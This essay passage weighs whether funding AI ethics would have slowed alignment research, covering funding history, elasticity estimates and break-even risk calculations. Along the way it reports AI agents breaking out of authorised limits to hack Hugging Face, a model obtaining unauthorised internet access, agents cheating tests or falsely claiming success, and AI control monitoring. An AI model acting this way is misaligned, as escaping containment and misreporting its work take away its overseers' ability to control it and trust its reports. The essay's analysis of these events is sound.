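The dilution objection depends on alignment research lowering the risk of catastrophe and on companies not doing that research anyway. Neither is certain, and both vary with the kind of research.

Companies paid for much of the early interpretability research. Chris Olah, who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for the study of the calculations inside a neural network, worked at Google and OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Companies have reason to fund this work because it helps them find faults in their products and reassure customers. But a company can drop a research team when money is tight, and an outside group can publish findings that embarrass a developer. Donor money therefore made the field somewhat more independent of companies, even where it paid for little additional research.

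Companies had even stronger reasons to study training. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method that became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People pick the better of two outputs from a model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is trained to produce outputs that the second rates highly. The researchers wanted to give machines goals that nobody could write down as a formula, which is an alignment problem. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model that only continued text into ChatGPT, which answers questions.

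ChatGPT was trained with a method from safety research and brought a lot of investment into AI, so that research probably sped up the technology its researchers feared. Defenders of the work reply that the method was fairly simple, that companies wanted usable products and would soon have found it or something like it, and that researchers need a basic method before they can study how it fails. Even if they are right, the research did some harm, because a delay of even a few months would have given researchers, regulators and everyone else a little more time.

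If some alignment research speeds up dangerous AI, losing a random part of it does less harm than it seems to. Suppose that of every ten projects, seven lower the risk by one unit each and three raise it by one unit each (again, invented figures). Together they lower it by four units, so dropping one at random raises the risk by 0.4 of a unit on average. A donor who could tell the two kinds apart could even have moved money from the harmful projects to ethics research, reducing the risk both by ending those projects and through the ethics research itself. In 2017, however, few people could have told them apart with any confidence.

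Donors made a clearer difference in "AI control", the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its developers. A developer might have a weaker but trusted model check a stronger one's work and send anything suspicious to a person. Redwood Research, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy supported, pioneered this work, and Coefficient Giving reports that institutions such as Britain's AI Security Institute now do it too. Losing this work would be among the most serious losses, because it began outside the largest laboratories and deals directly with models that hide their aims.

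But donor-funded work sometimes had other potential backers. Theorem, which develops ways to prove that AI-written code is correct, began as a research non-profit with the same donor's support and is now a start-up backed by investors. Investors might have funded similar work from the start, though it would perhaps have begun later.

After a decade of research there was still no reliable method for aligning a very capable system. Open Philanthropy wrote in its 2025 call that adversarial training, in which developers train a model on the inputs that made it misbehave, had failed to create agents that reliably avoid misaligned goals. It had also found few cases in which interpretability methods beat methods that use only a model's behaviour. Losing 5 per cent of the research might still have mattered, because basic research can take decades to yield usable techniques, and the work so far may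 have brought a solution closer. Without a reliable method, though, nobody can point to a catastrophe that the research has prevented.

### 2022 to 2024: good projects and a slow donor

Better language models gave alignment researchers something to experiment on. In early 2025 Berger described suggestive but not conclusive evidence for long-predicted dangers, such as models that act to preserve themselves or exploit the limits of human oversight. Researchers could now produce such behaviour in a laboratory and test remedies, so the same grant could fund more useful research than in 2017.

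Coefficient Giving, the main catastrophic-risk donor, admitted in 2025 that it had been "slow to act" on the view that better AI was raising the returns to technical safety work. Berger attributes the delay to trouble hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier technical grants. The organisation was apparently judging the prospects of new research by the results researchers got when the available models were too weak to study.

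This mistake probably cost alignment research much more than joint funding would have. The donor's technical grants rose by $111 million between 2024 and 2025. If researchers could have used only a third of that increase a year earlier, they missed out on $37 million in 2024. Moving a fifth of the 2024 technical budget to AI ethics would have taken $9 million. The donor left good alignment projects unfunded even though it had no ethics programme.

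Berger's regret about spending too slowly suggests that there were good alignment projects to fund. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the organisation's work on AI policy, said in late 2024 that it was short of good opportunities to fund, not money. But he was talking only about right-of-centre policy groups, so his remark is not evidence about the supply of alignment projects.

An ethics programme could still have made the slowness worse, because the people who approved strategy might have spent part of 2023 setting it up and taken even longer to see that technical research had become more productive. The programme could also have helped a little by hiring people who followed current AI systems closely and noticed how fast they were changing. No evidence settles which effect would have been larger.

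An elasticity of 0.3 to 0.6 seems plausible for these years, higher than before because there were more experiments worth funding. A 20 per cent cut in technical grants would have reduced the research they supported by 6 to 13 per cent. The field as a whole would have lost a smaller share, because the laboratories themselves employed a growing number of alignment researchers.

### 2025: a shortage of money

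By early 2025, according to Coefficient Giving, technical safety mainly lacked funding and talent, no longer useful research paradigms. Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million in five months through its call, and was ready to spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. It described the call as partly an experiment to measure demand. By the end of the year it had made more than 200 technical grants, worth almost four times the planned sum, though not all of them came from the call.

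When the donor asked for proposals, it found many that it thought worth funding. It might have lowered its standards to spend the money, and it will take years to judge the research. Still, a field with too few ideas or people would have struggled to use such an increase. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving told outside donors that it could usually point them to grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' least valuable AI safety grants. That claim was part of an appeal for funds, but it fits the rest of the evidence.

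Part of the new money went to computing power and salaries. Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to plan larger budgets for both, because some research requires expensive experiments and because grantees compete with companies for staff. Some of the people Coefficient Giving itself tries to hire could earn millions of dollars a year at an AI company. Higher pay may keep a good researcher from taking a job building products, but it adds no research if she would have stayed anyway. The technical budget was 3.4 times as large in 2025 as in 2024. That increase would have produced about 1.8 times as much research at an elasticity of 0.5, and less than 1.3 times as much at 0.2.

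The field was mostly short of senior researchers. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes strong programmes for bringing in young researchers but a shortage of senior ones to supervise them. Coefficient Giving puts the admission rate at MATS at 4 to 7 per cent, which also suggests that there is no lack of beginners. If the field had too few mentors, cutting funding for training places would have done little harm at first, but losing a few senior people would have done a lot.

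Some groups could have withstood a funding cut better than others. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) announced commitments to the safety laboratory FAR.AI from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others. If one of these funders had given less, the laboratory could have asked the rest for more. A new group relying on its first grant couldn't have done that, so new groups' research would probably have been cut first.

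Dilution would have slowed technical research the most in 2025. With an elasticity of 0.6 to 0.9, moving a fifth of the technical budget to AI ethics would have reduced the research that the donor paid for by 13 to 18 per cent. This loss would also have been the easiest to avoid, because Good Ventures was rich enough to pay for a modest ethics programme without cutting technical grants.

### 2026: a shortage of grantmakers

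A year later the main donor had more money than it could give away well. Muehlhauser (2026), in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, wrote that dozens of philanthropists hoped to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years. The few people able to find and check projects couldn't keep up. He expected a new grantmaker at Coefficient Giving to move more than $30 million in the first year, and said that with one fewer hire, that money would usually sit in an account for another year.

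The post was a job advertisement, and readers challenged it. Scott Alexander named five organisations, including MATS and the evaluation groups METR and Apollo, that he thought could each use another $10 million. He added that the Survival and Flourishing Fund allocates millions after a month or two of work by temporary evaluators, who often have less experience. Muehlhauser replied that some groups wanted money from other donors, some could spend more but not well enough to meet his organisation's standard, and some were waiting for staff to review them. Part of the shortage comes from the donor's own standards, which it could relax.

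Another reader estimated that about 50 grantmakers served roughly 1,400 people working on AI safety, or 28 each, and doubted that more grantmakers were needed. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the better comparison was with the people who could be working on safety if funded. The grantmaker added that creating new organisations for those people takes much more time than renewing a grant.

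If Muehlhauser is right, how much an ethics programme would slow alignment research in 2026 depends almost entirely on who runs it. Moving $10 million a year from a budget with unspent money would do little harm. But if one of the AI grantmakers left that work to run the programme, $30 million or more in safety grants might be delayed by a year. A donor could avoid this by hiring someone who knew AI ethics and wouldn't otherwise have joined the safety team.

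Coefficient Giving's largest grants suggest that it now thinks alignment research is scarce. It recently approved $160 million, its biggest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will expand rigorous alignment research. It is also giving Redwood Research more than $70 million over two years. Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, helped to investigate the incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The incident shows that alignment methods still fail on leading systems, and that outside experts are useful for investigating such failures.

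### AI agents as alignment researchers

Software that does alignment research could change the elasticity more than any hiring programme, because a donor can buy computing time immediately, while training a researcher takes years.

The first strong results came from Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents a problem that stands in for a future in which people must supervise machines smarter than themselves. A small, weak model labels examples, often wrongly, and a larger model learns from those labels. The aim is for the larger model to do as well as it would with correct labels. A method is scored by how much of the gap it closes between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the larger model could reach with correct labels. If those are 60 and 80 per cent, a method that gets the larger model to 75 per cent scores 0.75.

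Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) reports that two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and scored 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents that could share findings scored 0.97 in five days. The agents worked 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. At that price, a fifth of the donor's 2025 technical budget would pay for about 1,700 such projects.

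Despite the score, the agents' methods did not always transfer well. Their best method also worked on mathematics and coding problems, but another failed on coding. When Wen and colleagues tried a high-scoring method on a commercial-scale model with Anthropic's training system, it improved the result by half a point, which could have been chance. The agents also looked for ways to cheat. On the mathematics problems, they found that the most common answer was often right, which let them score well without solving the problem the researchers cared about.

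*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) showed that an AI agent could reduce several kinds of safety failure with little human help. In August, Anthropic reported a broader test in which agents tried to fix ten faults in models, including deception, privacy violations and sycophancy. The agents improved scores on all ten, closing between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap to a perfect score. The fixes also worked on tests that the agents hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. On deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on average, compared with 20 per cent for the proposals of six experienced safety researchers.

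The human researchers had a harder job, however. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), the full report, describes 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each given up to eight hours to develop one idea. They couldn't test it and try again, while the agents made more than 150 attempts in a single run on deception. Anthropic doesn't treat the result as a direct comparison, and it has an interest in showing that its product can do research. More surprisingly, the agents did no better when they started from the human researchers' ideas.

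In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap in 60 hours. Anthropic's released version had closed 72 per cent, using roughly 15,000 times as much training data.

These results weaken the claim that the field could never have made up for grants lost in 2017, because agents might now redo some of the missing work in days. But the agents relied heavily on published research. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their proposals used one known technique, which trains a model on its own non-sycophantic answers. If nobody had published that technique, the agents might have taken much longer to find it, or missed it. Early research may have become more valuable because machines can now build on it quickly.

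The faults in the August test were also the ones that researchers already knew how to measure. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that the decisive questions in alignment are different. Many of the group work at Britain's AI Security Institute, and the group includes Irving, who now leads Resolution. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts agree on what counts as success, from fuzzy ones, where they don't. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. Others are hard because human judgement is systematically wrong, and alignment depends on several of these.

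One such task is deciding what a test result means for a system that nobody can safely try out. Another is combining evidence whose errors are correlated. Suppose five studies conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five are wrong is one in 100,000. If all five rely on the same assumption, it could be one in ten. Agents with the same training are likely to make the same mistakes, so 500 reassuring studies from them may be little better evidence than one.

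Bowkis and colleagues expect these errors to be hard to spot even if no agent is trying to deceive. Developers train agents on human approval, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. In most sciences later experiments expose errors, but in alignment research an error might not show until a dangerous system is released. Current models already claim success they haven't earned. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said that it had finished in 29 per cent of samples.

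This argument is about future agents, and the group doesn't estimate how often the errors would occur. Anthropic's figures are more reassuring for now. A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 agent transcripts, or 2.4 per cent. It may have missed some, however, and Anthropic warns that future models may be harder to monitor. Anthropic also admits that the agents' fixes may have damaged abilities that nobody measured, and that it did not check whether the fixes would last through extensive further training.

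For crisp problems, then, money now buys research almost directly, and the elasticity may be close to 1. For fuzzy ones, the field still depends on a small number of people who can tell whether a result means what it seems to mean. Wen and colleagues say that the main bottleneck is shifting from generating and testing ideas to designing evaluations that agents can't game. Ethics researchers who study whether tests measure what they are meant to measure have part of that skill. A few grants to bring them into alignment research might speed it up rather than dilute it, although these researchers have no more experience than anyone else in judging a machine smarter than they are.

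A 20 per cent cut in the 2026 technical budget would reduce the research it funds by 4 to 9 per cent, assuming an overall elasticity of 0.2 to 0.4. The loss could approach 20 per cent if donors shift most of their spending to AI agents and the agents' work proves reliable. For now, a cut that left experienced researchers and grantmakers in place would do much less damage than an ethics programme that took up their time.

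## Which assumptions decide the answer?

Comparing lost alignment research with a better chance of a good law requires a common unit, such as percentage points of catastrophic risk. Nobody knows the true figures, so the calculation below uses invented ones to show how much changing one assumption changes the answer.

### A break-even calculation

Suppose donor-funded technical research lowers the chance of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, and an effective law on the most capable AI models would lower it by 2. If a donor moves 20 per cent of the technical budget to AI ethics research, then at an elasticity of 0.5 the technical research shrinks by about 10.6 per cent and the risk rises by about 0.106 points. To offset this, the ethics grants must make the law at least 5.3 percentage points more likely to pass, for example by raising its chance from 20 to 25.3 per cent.

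More generally, let *T* be the number of points by which the research lowers the risk, *L* the number by which the law would lower it, *c* the fraction of the budget the donor moves, and *e* the elasticity. To break even, the law's chance must rise by at least (*T*/*L*) × [1 − (1 − *c*)<sup>*e*</sup>]. This depends on *T* and *L* only through their ratio, so a person who thinks both figures are ten times too high gets the same break-even point.

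| Case | Research benefit lost (points of risk) | Rise in the law's chance needed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% moved, elasticity 0.2 | 0.04 | 2.2 |
| 20% moved, elasticity 0.5 | 0.11 | 5.3 |
| 20% moved, elasticity 1 | 0.20 | 10 |
| New money, technical grants unchanged | 0 | any rise |
| New money that could have gone to technical research, elasticity 0.5 | 0.10 | 4.8 |

As the last row shows, a donor with an extra sum equal to 20 per cent of the technical budget could instead spend it on alignment and gain about 0.10 points. Joint funding with new money is better than doing nothing, but ethics is still not the best use of that money.

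If the funding lowers the law's chances, it raises the risk overall. A fall of 3 percentage points would raise the risk by 0.06 points with new money, and by 0.17 points with money moved at an elasticity of 0.5. Better testing would help a little. If ethics research improved tests enough to cut the risk by 0.03 points, the law's chances would need to rise by 3.8 percentage points, rather than 5.3, for the funding to break even at an elasticity of 0.5.

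How demanding the 5.3-point threshold is depends on the law. Saving California's SB 1047 would have gained only a year's head start on SB 53 and some stricter clauses, which is worth much less than 2 points. A 10 to 15 per cent chance of saving it may therefore not be enough, even though it is above 5.3.

### Would the ethics money have been new?

People who make the dilution objection usually assume that ethics grants would have taken money from alignment grants, while supporters of joint funding reply that Moskovitz and Tuna could easily have paid for both. The supporters have the stronger case for 2024, when the main donor was underspending on technical research, but the weaker case for 2025.

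The future supply of money is uncertain. Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects $40 billion a year in new American giving, but that projection depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. Stan concludes that outside scrutiny of the leading AI companies will depend on how highly investors value those same companies. If the share sales disappoint, technical and ethics budgets would both shrink, and a donor who had promised new money might have to move existing money instead.

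A sceptic should change their mind if a donor started an ethics programme with its own staff and its technical grants kept growing as fast as planned. A supporter should change their mind if, after starting the programme, the donor turned down alignment projects it would have funded a year earlier.

### Did the companies lack methods or rules?

The ratio of *T* to *L* depends on how a catastrophe would come about. Research is worth more if nobody knows how to control a very capable AI, while a law is worth more if companies know how but neglect to do it or fear falling behind their rivals. With *T* at 3 points and *L* at 0.5, a 20 per cent cut at an elasticity of 0.5 would have to make the law 63 percentage points more likely. With *T* at 0.5 and *L* at 4, it would have to make the law only 1.3 percentage points more likely.

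People in the safety field hold both views. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews published by the safety laboratory FAR.AI, reports that the AI disaster interviewees described most often was a takeover by a system with the wrong goals. Some interviewees disputed its assumptions, and some worried more about instability, extreme inequality and failing institutions. They proposed both technical solutions and sensible regulation. In national security circles, the doubts are more about rules. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, which covers a survey by an American security institute, reports that respondents had little confidence that current or proposed measures matched the risk.

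The events of 2026 are the best evidence on this question so far. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing acted far outside their authorised limits and broke into Hugging Face. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused frontier training in August and shifted resources towards safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* set out work on securing its research environments, monitoring models' written reasoning, and alignment. In September a research model got internet access it wasn't meant to have, and OpenAI paused training again. It restarted after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

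Someone who thinks methods were lacking can point out that OpenAI had strong reasons to contain its agents after July, yet failed again within weeks of announcing better safeguards. Before restarting training, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found routes nobody had known about. A law requiring a company to contain its models can't give its engineers the knowledge they lack.

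Someone who thinks rules were lacking can reply that the September failure began with a configuration error, which a careful inspector might have caught. OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop training, what counted as a repair and when to start again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluation group METR and Redwood Research had found several other weaknesses in the company's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. A law could have required outside verification before training restarted. The EU's new rules would barely have applied to a model still in the laboratory.

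I find the second reading more persuasive for ordinary security failures and the first more persuasive for agents that search for a way out. But the outsiders who found the weaknesses came from the technical safety field, and Redwood depends heavily on funding from Coefficient Giving. A donor who moved money from such groups to AI ethics could have made a law on outside checks more likely while leaving fewer people able to carry out those checks.

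The accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September left the choice of safeguards largely to them. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. On 3 December the White House announced some deadlines (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). The companies agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

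Voluntary access has also produced findings that nobody else can check. Anthropic let METR study how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic did so because the details could help other developers go faster, which is a fair worry. A regulator with a legal right to the full evidence could have checked the conclusions without publishing the evidence.

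The break-even calculation treats research and law as separate, but each can make the other more useful. A law that orders companies to contain their models does more good if engineers know how to contain them. Suppose that the law is worth 2 points with today's research but only 0.5 with none, and that it has a 30 per cent chance of passing. Moving 20 per cent of the technical budget at an elasticity of 0.5 then makes the law less useful, and the rise in its chance of passing needed to break even goes from 5.3 points to 8.3. A ban on developing more capable models would be an exception, since it would need no method of controlling them.

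If a company refused to use a known safeguard and a disaster followed, that would be strong evidence for the political view. Repeated failures at companies that had accepted strict outside checks would support the technical view.

### How soon will dangerous AI arrive?

METR's study of Anthropic has strengthened the case for short timelines. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of the company's models have risen at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and saw no significant bottleneck to further acceleration. People still control the work. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that a naive extrapolation puts full "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI develops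 its own successor without human help, less than a year away. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder quoted by Hashim and Irwin, now thinks it more likely to become possible in 2027 than in 2028.

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, but progress only doubled, so either the ratings were inflated or something else was holding the work back. METR and Anthropic's researchers both said they were very uncertain how to interpret much of the redacted evidence. Faster progress on benchmarks also doesn't show how capable an AI must be to be dangerous. Many ethics researchers regard that danger as speculative, and a doubling at one company needn't change their minds.

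Timing matters because a coalition takes years to build. Suppose a new ethics programme adds nothing to a law's chances for three years, then 1 percentage point a year. If it had started in 2017, it would have added 7 points by 2027, passing the 5.3-point mark. If it had started in 2023, it would have added only 1 point by 2027 and would not pass the mark until 2031. Someone who expects dangerous AI in 2027 can therefore believe joint funding would have worked if it had started in 2017 but was a mistake by 2023. Someone who expects it in 2050 should care much less about the starting date.

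Short timelines could also make the loss of research more serious. If AI agents can turn money directly into alignment research, the elasticity approaches 1 and the break-even rise approaches 10 points. A later METR assessment that found a bottleneck, or a year in which progress slowed despite heavy use of AI, would be a good reason to lengthen the timeline estimates.

### Do the remedies overlap?

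The calculation assumes that ethics grants help to pass a law that reduces catastrophic risk. If only half of the laws they help to pass do so, the grants must raise the chance of passing a law by 10.6 percentage points. If only a fifth do, they must raise it by 26 points. New York City's and Colorado's laws give reason to expect a low share, while the case for a high share depends on outside audits and incident reporting.

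The new Congress will provide a test. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) describes plans that combine independent testing of advanced AI with consumer protections. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the leading proposals also include mandatory incident reporting, but lawmakers haven't agreed on which ideas could be included in a final law or whether federal rules should override state rules.

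Republicans seem more interested in catastrophic risk. Senator Ted Cruz told reporters he hoped both parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that members of both parties support compulsory safety frameworks for the most advanced models, and lists civil rights among the Democrats' likely priorities. The firm thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

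If Congress passes one law whose audits cover both hiring software and advanced models, people who doubt that work on AI ethics and catastrophic risk overlaps should reconsider. If Republicans will vote for the law only without its civil rights clauses, an alliance with ethics groups would look like a disadvantage in Washington, whatever it achieved in California. Either result would be weak evidence about whether funding ethics research in 2017 would have helped, because far fewer voters cared about AI then.

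### Do donors help or harm their allies?

In the 2026 elections, money from people who fear an AI catastrophe supported legislators behind both kinds of law. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Public First, a political group funded by Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other safety advocates, spent more than $63 million. Ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won, including Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law.

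The group also spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, who lost his primary. Leading the Future, the industry-backed fund, spent $8 million opposing him. Forty-one of the 48 candidates it supported won, but many were in safe seats, so the two success rates aren't comparable. Neither rate measures how many votes a donor's name gained or lost.

Elections are also a poor guide to how donors affect researchers, because an ethics institute needs people to trust its findings, while a candidate can use a donor's money to buy advertisements. Critics such as Venkatasubramanian and Raji already distrusted Open Philanthropy's influence in 2023, and they may distrust the next wave of money more, since much of it would come from shares in AI companies. An institute that audited Anthropic with money from Anthropic's shareholders would often have to defend its independence.

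Funding could make the law more or less likely, so the average effect matters. If it has a 70 per cent chance of making the law 10 points more likely and a 30 per cent chance of making it 10 points less likely, the expected gain is 4 points, less than the 5.3 needed for joint funding to come out ahead. At 80 and 20 per cent, the gain is 6 points, which is enough. A researcher could test the effect by showing legislative staff the same policy brief with different funders named on the cover. The groups that have taken money through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's fairness track could also say whether they lost any partners because of it.

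### Two consistent sets of assumptions

The two sets of assumptions below are invented, but a reasonable person could hold either. In the first, the donor starts early and mostly uses money from other causes, and the main danger is that companies won't take precautions unless a law makes them. In the second, the donor starts late and takes the money from alignment research, and the main danger is that nobody knows how to control AI systems.

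| Assumption | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Programme starts | 2017 | 2023 |
| Cut in technical grants | 5% | 20% |
| Elasticity | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Worth of technical research | 1 point | 2 points |
| Worth of an effective law | 3 points | 1 point |
| Rise in the chance of some AI law | 6 points | 3 points |
| Share of such laws that reduce catastrophic risk | a half | a third |
| Effect on the risk of catastrophe | falls by 0.08 points | rises by 0.24 points |

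Under the first set of assumptions, the law reduces risk by 0.09 points (6 per cent × ½ × 3) and the lost research raises it by 0.01. Under the second, the law reduces risk by 0.01 points and the lost research raises it by 0.25.

Changing one belief at a time shows that, with these numbers, the source of the money decides whether joint funding helps or harms, while the worth of the law mostly affects by how much. If the donor in the second set uses new money that would not otherwise have gone to alignment, the risk falls by 0.01 points instead of rising. If the donor in the first set cuts technical grants by 20 per cent at an elasticity of 0.6, the risk rises by about 0.04 points. Tripling the worth of the law in the second set still leaves joint funding well behind, and cutting the share of useful laws in the first set from a half to a fifth still leaves it ahead.
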